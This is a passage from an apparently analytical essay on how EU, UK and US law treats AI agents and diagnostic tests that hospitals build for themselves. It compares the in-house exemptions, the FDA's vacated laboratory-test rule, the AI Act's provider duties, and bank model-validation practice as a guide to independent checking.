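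Some protection remains. The general safety requirements still apply, and a hospital that managed risk properly would probably keep a record of its agent's steps anyway. The AI Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency duties for certain systems apply regardless of a device's class. The Act also has a second route to high-risk status, through a list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients, so an in-house agent that decided whom an emergency department sees first could still be high-risk.

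The joint guidance is not binding, and it leaves the Commission free to issue its own guidance on the Act. But Article 6(1) makes assessment by a notified body a condition of high-risk status, and in-house devices do not need that assessment. It would therefore be difficult to reach a different result by interpretation alone, and lawmakers would probably have to close the gap.

### Britain's exemption by guidance

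Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These exempt health institutions that make in vitro diagnostics, provided they use the diagnostics on the same premises or nearby and do not transfer them to another legal entity. The regulations contain no such exemption for other devices, including software.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) nevertheless lets hospitals act as if there were an exemption. In *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated on January 20, 2026, it admits this gap in the law and says it intends to introduce a formal exemption. For now, it advises health institutions to treat the exemption as applying to all medical devices if they meet the two conditions and follow leading practice guidelines. It notes that its earlier guidance also allowed this and that the practice is long-standing.

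A British hospital that builds a discharge agent is therefore relying on the regulator's policy. The policy probably protects the hospital from enforcement by the MHRA, but it is only guidance and cannot change the regulations. A patient harmed by the agent could argue in court that the agent should have gone through the full assessment, and it is unclear how a judge would rule.

Britain's two conditions are easier to meet than the EU's because they do not require a hospital to search for an equivalent product, but they are stricter about where a device can go. The exemption does not cover a device that patients take home. The MHRA counts even a loan or gift to another legal entity as a transfer, so a hospital that gave its agent to a neighbouring hospital would take on all the usual duties of a manufacturer.

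The MHRA allows outside parties to help make a device if the hospital keeps enough control over their work, for instance through regular audits and mandatory notice of relevant changes. If the supplier of a language model counts as such a party, a single hospital would struggle to audit it but might be able to negotiate advance notice of changes to the model. When a device moves between sites of the same legal entity, a designated officer, similar to the American laboratory director, must oversee it.

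Northern Ireland follows the EU regulations, as the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* confirms. A hospital in Belfast would have to search for an equivalent product before building its agent, while a hospital in Manchester would not.

### The proposal to loosen the conditions

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed to amend both device regulations. It wants to keep most of the strict conditions but considers some an unnecessary burden on hospitals. The rules for diagnostics differ in important ways from those for other devices, and LabMed, the British association for laboratory medicine, has set out the old and new diagnostics rules side by side.

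| Condition | Present rule | Proposal for medical devices | Proposal for diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | None to another legal entity | Allowed to another health institution for justified reasons of public health, patient health or safety, or for an emergency | Same as for medical devices |
| Equivalent product | Hospital must justify why none meets its patients' needs | Justification stays, but the hospital may continue for up to 10 years after learning of one | Deleted |
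| Documentation | Must explain the facility, process, design and performance (for diagnostics, class D only) | Need only let the authority check the safety requirements | Same, for class D only, and not for accredited laboratories |
| Public declaration | Device meets the safety requirements, or reasons why not | Unchanged | Laboratory may declare its accreditation instead |

The discharge agent would fall under the column for medical devices, so the hospital would still have to justify building it. The ten-year period is generous for software whose underlying model may change several times a year. It is easier to defend for a physical device, because a hospital may have bought equipment and trained staff to make it. The period also begins only when the hospital becomes aware of a suitable product, which gives hospitals a reason not to look hard for one.

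Allowing transfers could help patients, since a small hospital could use an agent that a larger one had spent months testing. Both hospitals would have to keep track of the device, and the receiving hospital would have to report any incident to the one that made it. The present article provides no such channel for reporting failures. However, the proposal does not expressly require the maker to warn the other hospitals when it finds a fault itself, although the maker's duty to take corrective action might be read to include this. Nor does it expressly require the receiving hospital to test the device on its own patients first, which would be essential for an agent.

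The proposal would also stop most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to AI in medical devices, whether a company sold the device or a hospital built it. The Commission could instead write AI requirements into device law, and it would gain the power to add requirements for new technologies to the general safety requirements in Annex I, which in-house devices must meet. Depending on how the Commission used this power, the reform could put AI-specific duties on a hospital's own agent for the first time under device law. But the power is optional, and until the Commission used it, commercial agents would lose protections that in-house agents already lack.

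Laboratory professionals generally like the proposal. In a position statement published by LabMed, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) supports its adoption and calls Article 5(5) "one of the most debated articles in practice". EFLM welcomes the removal of the equivalence condition for diagnostics and the greater freedom to transfer tests, though it also sees weaknesses in the proposal. The proposal would save its members a lot of paperwork. The argument for deleting the condition is stronger for their tests than for agents, because many of these laboratories already work under an accreditation standard specific to their field.

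The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, also welcomes easier transfers and lighter administration, and its support explicitly covers software. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) wants more certainty about how authorities will apply the rules. It proposed an amendment that would oblige the Commission to issue guidance to hospitals and national authorities, which would clarify, for example, when shared instructions become a device.

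The main objections concern AI and independent checks in general, not in-house devices specifically. The Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2026), wants the AI Act to keep applying to medical devices as it does now. It values the Act's requirements on transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity, and argues that the Act already lets manufacturers combine their paperwork. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. Those companies earn money from such checks, unlike the doctors who agree with them about AI.

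The member states' governments adopted their joint position, called a general approach, in the Council of the EU on December 8, 2026. In the European Parliament, the public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council of the EU (2026) reported in June that Parliament planned to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that it would vote in December. The UK government expects the EU to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027, and the present conditions apply until it is adopted.

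### How anyone could tell whether hospitals comply

National authorities may inspect hospitals that use the exemption and may restrict particular types of in-house device. Article 5(5) sets no inspection schedule, whereas inspectors generally visit American laboratories every two years. A hospital could therefore ignore several of the exemption's conditions for years before anyone outside noticed.

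The article also creates no central register of in-house devices. Hospitals may publish their declarations on their websites, or on a page run by the national authority where one exists. National rules can also differ, and the guide from Norway's regulator, Legemiddelverket, has a section on possible national provisions. To count these devices across Europe, someone would have to combine many separate lists, which would omit any hospital that failed to publish a declaration. They would also have to decide how many devices to count when a hospital has made a dozen agents from the same model and tools.

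In 2025, Britain's MHRA surveyed organisations with an interest in the exemption. Such a survey can show which rules hospitals find difficult, but it measures compliance poorly. Hospitals that have never heard of the exemption are unlikely to answer, and those knowingly breaking the rules have little reason to say so.

The public declarations would allow a more direct check in the EU. A researcher could list the hospitals that have described their own AI tools in journals or the press and count how many have declared those tools. A missing declaration would mean either that the hospital had broken the rule or that it had decided its tool was not a medical device. Asking these hospitals which it was would also show how often hospitals avoid the conditions by how they describe a tool's purpose.

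## The case for treating the institution as a manufacturer

Under Europe's exemption for hospitals, a patient's legal protection depends on who made the device. Supporters of equal duties for hospitals and manufacturers think this is a mistake. If an AI discharge agent proposes ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, the patient is in the same danger whether the hospital bought the agent or built it. The patient did not choose the maker and probably doesn't know who it was. Supporters therefore argue that anyone who designs a tool and uses it on people should have a manufacturer's duties, including proving that it works and reporting its failures.

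The FDA took this position on laboratory-developed tests. Its court brief, *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024), argued that makers should not escape oversight through "business decisions that are irrelevant to their products' safety or effectiveness". A laboratory that sells results and a company that sells test kits may use the same chemistry to answer the same question. The brief gives the example of a blood test that measures a protein perfectly but is wrongly claimed to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. It would give patients wrong diagnoses however skilled the laboratory's staff were.

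The FDA also argued that unequal rules discourage useful products. A company that pays for a review has to compete with laboratories that do not, so it has less reason to develop a new test.

However, tools that pose the same risk to each patient may still warrant different duties, because a review costs roughly the same however many people use the tool. Suppose a review costs $300,000 and removes a fault that would harm one patient in 10,000. A vendor whose agent handles a million discharges would prevent 100 injuries at $3,000 each, while a hospital with 20,000 discharges would prevent two at $150,000 each. This difference supports lighter duties for tools that few people use, whoever made them, but it does not support exempting a laboratory that runs its own test on millions of people.

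### Five decades of unused authority

The FDA says it has had power over these tests since 1938 and has expressly claimed it since 1973. In 1976 Congress created the present system for regulating medical devices, which sorts them by risk and requires the agency to review many of the riskier ones before sale. The FDA applied this system to commercial test kits but generally chose not to enforce it against laboratories' own tests, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Most of those tests were simple at the time, and hospital laboratories made them in small numbers for local patients.

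The agency tried several times to change this policy. It drafted a new policy in 1992 but did not finish it after laboratories objected. In 2006 it proposed guidance for tests whose results a doctor could not independently derive, a concern that now applies to much medical AI, but never finalised it. It made a broader proposal in 2014, and in 2016 a committee of the House of Representatives told the agency to stop and work with Congress on a law.

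The VALID Act would have set up one regulatory system for commercial and laboratory-made tests. In 2022 the Senate put it into a bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA, but Congress left it out of the final law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA then decided to act under the powers it believed it already had.

### The 2024 rule and its estimated value

On May 6, 2024, the FDA issued a rule that added the phrase "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) explains that the legal definition of a device does not depend on who makes it. It also argues that laboratories' tests had become riskier since 1976 because more people use them, they rely more on complex instruments and software, and they more often guide critical decisions.

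Laboratories would have had to start reporting injuries and malfunctions after one year, and to register and label their tests after two. Review before use would have begun after three and a half years for the riskiest tests and four years for others that needed it. The FDA expected about half of the tests not to need review.

Even this rule treated some makers more leniently than others. The FDA planned not to require review of tests already on the market unless laboratories changed them significantly. It made a similar exception for tests that a health system makes for its own patients when no authorised test meets their needs. These exceptions protected patients' access to tests but left many existing tests without the review that the FDA considered important.

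The agency estimated that the rule would bring $3.51 billion a year in benefits, mainly by preventing harm from misdiagnosis, and cost $1.29 billion a year. Its estimates ranged widely, from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion for benefits and from $566 million to $3.56 billion for costs.

The benefits depend heavily on the FDA's assumptions that 10 percent of tested patients receive a laboratory-developed test and that 38 percent of those patients receive a "problematic" one. Its first draft used 50 percent and 47 percent. Commenters objected, and some cited the Utah study, in which such tests made up 3.9 percent of orders. The FDA chose 10 percent by professional judgement because the Utah figure came from a single institution. It based the 38 percent on New York State's reviews of laboratory tests and on COVID-19 tests that laboratories had submitted to the FDA. It also considered 22 percent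 and 54 percent for this second assumption.

Lowering either assumption reduces the estimated benefits proportionally. If only 3.9 percent of patients received these tests, the benefits would be about $1.37 billion, barely more than the costs. If, in addition, only 22 percent of those patients received a problematic test, the benefits would fall to about $0.79 billion. The costs would change much less, because they depend mainly on how many tests laboratories make. The rule's benefits therefore exceed its costs under the FDA's main assumptions, but may not under plausible alternatives.

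The burden would also have been uneven. The FDA expected the rule to affect 1,181 laboratories at first, so each would have paid roughly $1 million a year on average. Most were small businesses, and the agency accepted that some might raise prices, cut back or close.

### Why the Texas court rejected the rule

Two laboratory associations, ACLA and AMP, challenged the rule in court. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck it down nationwide, ruling that laboratory-developed tests are professional services, not devices.

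Jordan began with the legal definition of a device, which lists seven kinds of thing, such as instruments, machines and implants, and ends with "other similar or related article". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. Everything on this list is a physical object, so Jordan concluded that the definition leaves out services, even those that use physical tools. A radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device but does not make one, and a heart operation is not a device just because the surgeon uses instruments. Jordan thought that under the FDA's reading, nearly every medical procedure would count as manufacturing.

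The court also relied on CLIA, the 1988 law on laboratories. Jordan reasoned that CLIA would have been largely pointless if the FDA had already had authority over these tests. Under the FDA's reading, laboratory professionals would also have been breaking device law for decades, which can be a crime, with only the agency's forbearance to protect them.

The ruling concerned the FDA's legal power. Jordan did not decide whether the agency had weighed its evidence reasonably, so the ruling is not evidence that laboratories' own tests are safe enough without FDA review.

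### The best reply to the ruling

The comparison with surgery is the weakest part of the court's reasoning. FDA distinguished between designing a test and performing it. A surgeon decides how to use the instruments during each operation, but a laboratory fixes the components, steps and specifications of a test once and uses them for every sample. Even careful staff will reproduce an error in the design. Similarly, a doctor's judgement about one patient is a service, but the instructions and permissions that a hospital sets once for an AI agent and applies to thousands of discharges are much more like a product.

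The agency also objected that, under the laboratories' position, it could regulate the parts of a test but not the whole test, which is what patients depend on. This objection is even stronger for agents, because faults can come from how the parts work together, as Duke's developers found with Scout.

The FDA answered that CLIA and device law serve different purposes. CLIA governs how well a laboratory performs its tests, while device law covers whether a test's design makes it safe and useful for patients. CLIA does not require proof of clinical validity, so it would still have a purpose if the FDA regulated the tests too.

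The FDA's history is harder to defend. Jordan found that the agency had claimed no authority over laboratories' tests between 1976 and 1992. The FDA pointed to a 1977 regulation that excused laboratories from registering if they mainly used devices made by others, which implied that a laboratory could be a manufacturer. But that regulation gave little notice of such a broad power, and laboratories had good reason to think the rules did not apply to them.

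The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered these arguments. Papagiannopoulos suggests in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA might have won under an earlier doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024.

### The rescission and Congress's response

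The FDA formally removed the rule's wording in September 2025. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimated that losing the rule would save $1.44 billion a year but forgo $3.72 billion in benefits. On these main estimates, the country would be about $2.3 billion a year worse off. The analysis reversed the 2024 calculation and adjusted it for inflation, so it added no new evidence. The agency also warned that the ranges for savings and forgone benefits overlapped and that it had not counted any effect on innovation.

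The ruling restricted the FDA more than the American Hospital Association suggested when it welcomed the change as a "return to enforcement discretion". The FDA could have ended its old policy of discretion whenever it chose, but after the ruling it would probably need a new law to regulate these tests.

Congress had passed no such law by March 2026, according to Papagiannopoulos. Besides the VALID Act, members had repeatedly proposed the VITAL Act, which would have left the tests under CLIA. Representative Neal Dunn's May 2026 bill would also build on CLIA. Neither Dunn's bill nor the VITAL Act would treat a laboratory as a device manufacturer.

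### Software that an American hospital writes for itself

The court's emphasis on physical objects raises the question of whether software can be a device. The FDA's lawyers had tried to keep this question out of the case by arguing that the rule concerned physical test systems. After the ruling, Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud argued in *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* that the decision opened the way to challenge the FDA's regulation of other services as devices. A hospital might argue, for instance, that its discharge agent is only part of the care its doctors provide, and so not a device.

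That argument has a serious weakness. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some kinds of medical software from the definition of a device. It would have had little reason to do so if software could never be a device. The Texas ruling also does not bind other courts, so it has not settled the FDA's authority over software.

The Cures Act exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four criteria:

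- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

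None of these criteria concerns who wrote the software. The same legal definition therefore applies to a hospital's own agent and a vendor's agent with the same purpose.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The main relaxation is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate the field. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance does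 not specifically mention AI.

The discharge agent could meet all four criteria if it read only the written record and showed a doctor the evidence for each proposed order. The fourth would be the hardest to meet, because a link to a laboratory result lets the doctor check that the result is real but may not explain why the agent chose a particular dose. A doctor with 40 proposals to sign may also have no time to check them. If the hospital let the agent place orders without a doctor's approval, the agent would no longer be supporting a professional's decision and would fall outside the exemption.

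Even if the agent is a device, the hospital may not have all of a manufacturer's duties. Under device law, licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice are exempt from registration, injury reporting and the usual review for moderate-risk devices. FDA argued that this exemption covers only individual practitioners, which would mean that a doctor who writes a tool for her own patients could qualify but the hospital that employs her could not.

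A hospital would have a better argument about "commercial distribution", because some duties, including that route to review, apply only to devices that a maker distributes commercially. The FDA argued that a laboratory distributes its test commercially when it sells the use of it. That reasoning might not apply to a hospital, which usually charges for a patient's care and not for the use of its discharge agent. American law probably counts some hospital-built agents as devices, but it is unclear whether a hospital must have them reviewed before use. Congress could settle this by adopting Scott Gottlieb's proposed framework for in-house models.

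### The EU's decision to make the user a provider

The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach to the Texas court. An organisation that builds an AI system counts as its provider if it puts the system into service under its own name, even if it never sells it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a public agency that builds a tool only for itself can be a provider. The agency might argue that an unbranded internal tool is not in service "under its own name", but that reading would make the words about own use nearly meaningless.

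An organisation can also become the provider of a tool it bought. A bank takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk tool or gives a general tool a new high-risk purpose. This matters for agents because an organisation can turn a general language model into a recruitment tool just by writing instructions for it.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, deciding who can receive public benefits, and judging whether a person is creditworthy. An AI company's use of an unreleased model in its own research is generally not on this list.

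Suppose a hospital builds an agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Before using it, the hospital must identify the risks to applicants and reduce them. It must check that the agent's data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must test the agent's accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. The hospital also needs a quality management system, and must keep technical documentation for ten years.

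The hospital then declares that the agent complies, applies a CE mark and registers it in an EU database. Once the agent is in use, the hospital must monitor its performance and report serious incidents to the authorities. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides how far to fine its public bodies.

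Because the hospital is also the deployer, it must assign trained people to oversee the agent and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It must also write instructions for itself, which are useful because the recruitment staff may know nothing about the tests the agent's developers ran.

Oddly, the AI Act would impose all these duties on a hospital for the agent that ranks nurses, but probably not for the agent that proposes drug doses, if the dosing agent is exempt as an in-house medical device.

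The Act also exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that puts applicants' CVs into a common format might be exempt. One that ranks applicants by predicting their performance would not be, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment.

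### Equal duties without an outside check

For most uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the assessment required before use, without involving a notified body. It checks its quality system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their providers may need an outside assessment, particularly if they have not fully applied official technical standards.

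A company that sells a recruitment tool follows the same procedure, so the Act treats the two makers equally. But an in-house builder has no independent customer who could test the tool and refuse it.

Self-assessment under the Act is still stricter than ordinary self-oversight. The hospital must produce evidence that an authority can inspect later, and a false declaration can have legal consequences. If the hospital substantially modifies the agent, it must also repeat the assessment. Replacing the underlying language model could count as a substantial modification if the change affects compliance and the hospital did not plan for it in the original assessment. A cautious hospital would decide in advance which model changes it will allow and how it will test them.

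The hospital may need information from the model's supplier to do this work. The Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation of the models' abilities and limits to organisations that build on them, though it exempts many open models. However, suppliers do not have to disclose in it whether the hospital's test questions were in the training data.

### The new deadlines

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems, so how well they work in practice is unknown. An amendment adopted in 2026 moved the deadline for the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

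The delay matters even more for tools already in use, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that enter service before the relevant deadline unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A private employer that starts using its own hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the provider's duties for years, while one that starts a month later could not. Agents whose makers change them often may soon lose the exemption, but it still gives employers a reason to deploy early and then avoid major changes, including some that would make the agent safer.

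## The case for an independent checker

Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that builds a recruitment agent has a manufacturer's duties but usually assesses the agent itself. Supporters of independent checking think who checks an agent matters more than the maker's legal status. On this view, a hospital may keep using a discharge agent it built if someone with no stake in it tests it and can block its use. The checker would do the job of the pharmacists who could have turned down a vendor's product.

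A checker may be a state official, a private accreditor, or a colleague at the same institution. New York State reviews tests that laboratories develop themselves, while private accreditors inspect the laboratories that hire them. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Large banks have long used separate validation teams on their own staff.

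| Form of checking | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Can the checker stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State review | State law | Laboratory, through fees | Evidence for each test | Yes, for samples from New York |
| Private accreditation | Laboratory, from a list CMS approves | Laboratory | Records and working practices, during a visit | Indirectly, by withdrawing accreditation |
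| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody has to | Hospital | Whatever the hospital chooses to show | No |
| Internal validation team | The institution | The institution | Potentially everything | Only if managers give it that power |

### Checkers from outside

New York's reviewers are the most independent of these checkers. A laboratory anywhere in the country needs a New York permit to test samples from the state, and it cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. The state examines clinical validity, which CLIA does not require, as well as measurement. It reviews the riskiest tests in full before use and allows some others into use sooner. The FDA trusted this system enough that its 2024 rule would have exempted tests approved by New York from the agency's own review before use.

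But the reviewers mostly judge evidence that the laboratory has gathered. They can see that a study is too small, but they would struggle to notice a bad result that the laboratory left out. A file would also be a poor basis for approving an AI agent. If the supplier replaced the language model a month later, the reviewers would have to assess the agent again, because their approval was based on the old model.

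Private accreditors are in a weaker position because they depend on fees from the laboratories they inspect, and a laboratory that dislikes a strict accreditor can switch to another. CMS limits this problem by approving the accreditors and repeating some of their inspections. The College of American Pathologists, a large accreditor, sends inspectors who work in other laboratories. These inspectors know the work well, but they may hesitate to be harsh when they inspect one another's laboratories.

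The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, assess its risks and biases, monitor it in use and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification the two organisations planned to offer later. A hospital could follow the guidance closely without anyone outside the hospital testing its discharge agent. The guidance would matter much more if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, because many hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments.

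An outside checker would need to run an agent, not just read about it. The main argument for putting the checker inside the institution is that an internal team could more easily get access to a test copy of the hospital's record system.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks are the best place to see how internal checkers perform. A bank's model for predicting which borrowers will fail to repay is an in-house tool that the bank relies on for decisions about lending and its own safety. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on such models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

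SR 11-7 asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who could find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These critics needed the right incentives, so they should not be people who built the model, used it or stood to gain from its approval. They also needed the technical skill to understand the model and enough standing in the bank for managers to act on what they found. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed their work critically.

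The guidance divided validation into three parts, all of which would suit the discharge agent:

- Checking *conceptual soundness* means asking whether the design suits the job. For the agent, a validator might ask whether a language model should add up doses at all. Duke's team in effect answered this question when it told Scout to stop calculating them.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model still works as its data and surroundings change. The validator would rerun the agent's tests after a change of language model or a new style of note-taking.
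- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what happened. A hospital could count how many of the agent's proposed doses pharmacists later corrected.

SR 11-7 also told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to validate the ones they bought. A hospital that kept a similar inventory would at least know how many agents it was running.

On April 17, 2026, the three supervisors replaced this guidance. The law firm Orrick says in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old version. The new version still covers testing, validation, monitoring and the division of responsibilities, but failure to comply now "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The supervisors now expect the guidance to be most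 relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models.

The loss of supervisory criticism could weaken a bank's own validators. A validator who objected to a model could once warn managers that an examiner might raise the same objection. Supervisors can still act against unsafe banking, but a manager who wants to launch a model quickly now has less to fear from ignoring the guidance itself.

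The new guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank uses a statistical score to estimate whether applicants will repay, and an AI agent that reads their documents, looks up the score and drafts a decision. The guidance covers the score but not the agent. If the agent misread an applicant's income, the bank could make a bad decision even though the score was well validated. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out such problems for themselves. The supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so they have postponed the question rather than decided that agents need no validation. For now, the supervisors have written no instructions for agents that a hospital could follow if it wanted to copy the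 banks' method.

### Why banks gained from low estimates

A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose money. Supervisors require a minimum amount, and banks often want to hold less because they regard capital as an expensive way to fund loans. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, the minimum could depend on the bank's own estimates of risk. The Cato Institute's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* explains that German banks could choose between this approach and a more traditional one that did not use their estimates.

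Under the Basel II formula, a bank's own estimate of default risk affects how much capital it needs. Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans to large companies, with an average of two and a half years left to run. If a company defaults, the bank loses 45 percent of what that company owes. If the bank estimates that 1 percent of the companies will default within a year, its capital requirement is about €7.4 million. If it estimates 0.5 percent, the requirement falls by a quarter, to about €5.6 million, even though the loans are just as risky.

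A validator would find it hard to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. Suppose a bank with 1,000 borrowers predicts that 1 percent will default, when the true rate is 1.5 percent. The bank would expect 10 defaults and typically see about 15. But even if its prediction were right, it would see 15 or more about 8 percent of the time. With 10,000 borrowers, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance if defaults were independent. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank can blame a bad year on the economy.

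### What researchers found in German and American banks

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses German data on individual loans to examine what banks did with this freedom. Banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two approaches within the same bank. They could also compare banks' predictions with the defaults that followed.

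In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the default rates banks estimated for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank predicted that 1 percent of its borrowers would default, the true figure would be 1.5 to 2 percent. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than loans made under the traditional one, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

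The financial crisis began soon after the reform, and even an honest forecaster might have underestimated defaults in those years. But the crisis does not easily explain the higher interest rates. It also does not explain why, in the 2022 version, Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at the banks that gained more from it. The incentive explains that pattern better than bad luck or poor statistics.

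Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, studied the problem in the United States using syndicated loans, which are large loans shared by several banks. Each bank must estimate the chance that the same borrower will default, so differences between their estimates cannot come from lending to different companies. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a lower capital requirement, reported lower risk. This link persisted when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks, so it cannot be explained just by some banks always being more optimistic. It was also stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate reduces the requirement more or is harder to challenge.

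In an earlier version of their paper, from 2014, Plosser and Santos reported that banks' estimates for their portfolios differed by as much as one percentage point. A gap of that size could raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio (capital divided by assets weighted for risk) by as much as 33 percent, for example from 9 percent to 12 percent. Slides by Santos, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, put the largest effect at a 20 percent cut in risk-weighted assets, which would raise the ratio by 25 percent. The average bank would have gained less than either figure.

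The researchers also compared each bank's risk estimates with the interest rates it charged. At banks with little capital, the estimates explained less of the variation in rates. These banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of the estimates they gave their supervisors.

These results count against the idea that any separate checker is enough. German supervisors had to approve a bank's models before it could use them to set its capital. Basel II also required the unit responsible for a bank's risk ratings to be independent of the staff who made the loans. Banks still underreported risk. However, neither study compared banks with strong validation teams to banks with weak ones, so they cannot show whether effective challenge prevented even larger errors.

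### Whether hospitals and agencies have a similar incentive

A hospital has a less direct incentive than a bank to want good test results, since no regulator lets it keep less money in reserve because its discharge agent scores 95 percent instead of 90. But it still has reasons to be optimistic about the agent. It has already paid for it, its managers may have promised savings, and the developers want to see their work in use. If a member of Duke's staff who wants to share a saved instruction also chooses its test cases, that person has a small version of the bank's incentive.

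Public agencies may have stronger reasons to be optimistic. An agency that builds a tool to detect benefit fraud can report every stopped payment as a saving. Some of the affected claimants will have done nothing wrong, but the agency will learn of its mistakes only if they appeal, and many may not.

The parallel with banks is much closer when the law bases an institution's duties on its own estimate of risk. The AI Act does this by letting providers exempt a listed system from the high-risk duties if they judge that it poses no significant risk. A hospital that assesses its own agent saves money by reaching that conclusion, as a bank does by reporting a low default rate.

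Errors are also easier to hide in a hospital. Researchers could expose the German banks because a central database recorded their loans and defaults are documented. A wrong dose may go unrecorded because a doctor corrects it or never notices it. Hospitals probably have less reason than banks to distort their numbers, but they are less likely to get caught if they do. Even an honest team that believes in its agent can choose easy cases and explain away the failures.

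The bank studies concern models that return a single number, so they don't show how hard it is to validate an agent that works in many steps. Their findings about people should apply better to agents, because a validator who reports to the manager responsible for the savings from a tool will be under pressure to approve it, whatever kind of software it is.

A hospital could reduce that pressure by having its validators report to the medical director or the board. The validators should write their own test charts, keep them from the developers and have the power to switch the agent off. Many small hospitals could not afford such a team. Two of them could test each other's agents, which would also provide some external validation, but each would have a reason to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. Adding a third hospital would help, because no hospital would then have to check the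 one that checks it.

Another remedy is to give less weight to the institution's own estimate. Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler rules might work better than complex ones. In 2017 the international committee behind the Basel agreements set a floor that will eventually require a bank using its own models to report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. A comparable rule for hospitals might require every agent that proposes drug orders to undergo a minimum outside test, even if the hospital considers the agent low-risk. The hospital could still do more testing of its own.

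### Britain's plan for supervised use

Britain is considering a stronger role for outside checkers of medical AI. In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. The Commission, led by two practising doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on September 10, 2026.

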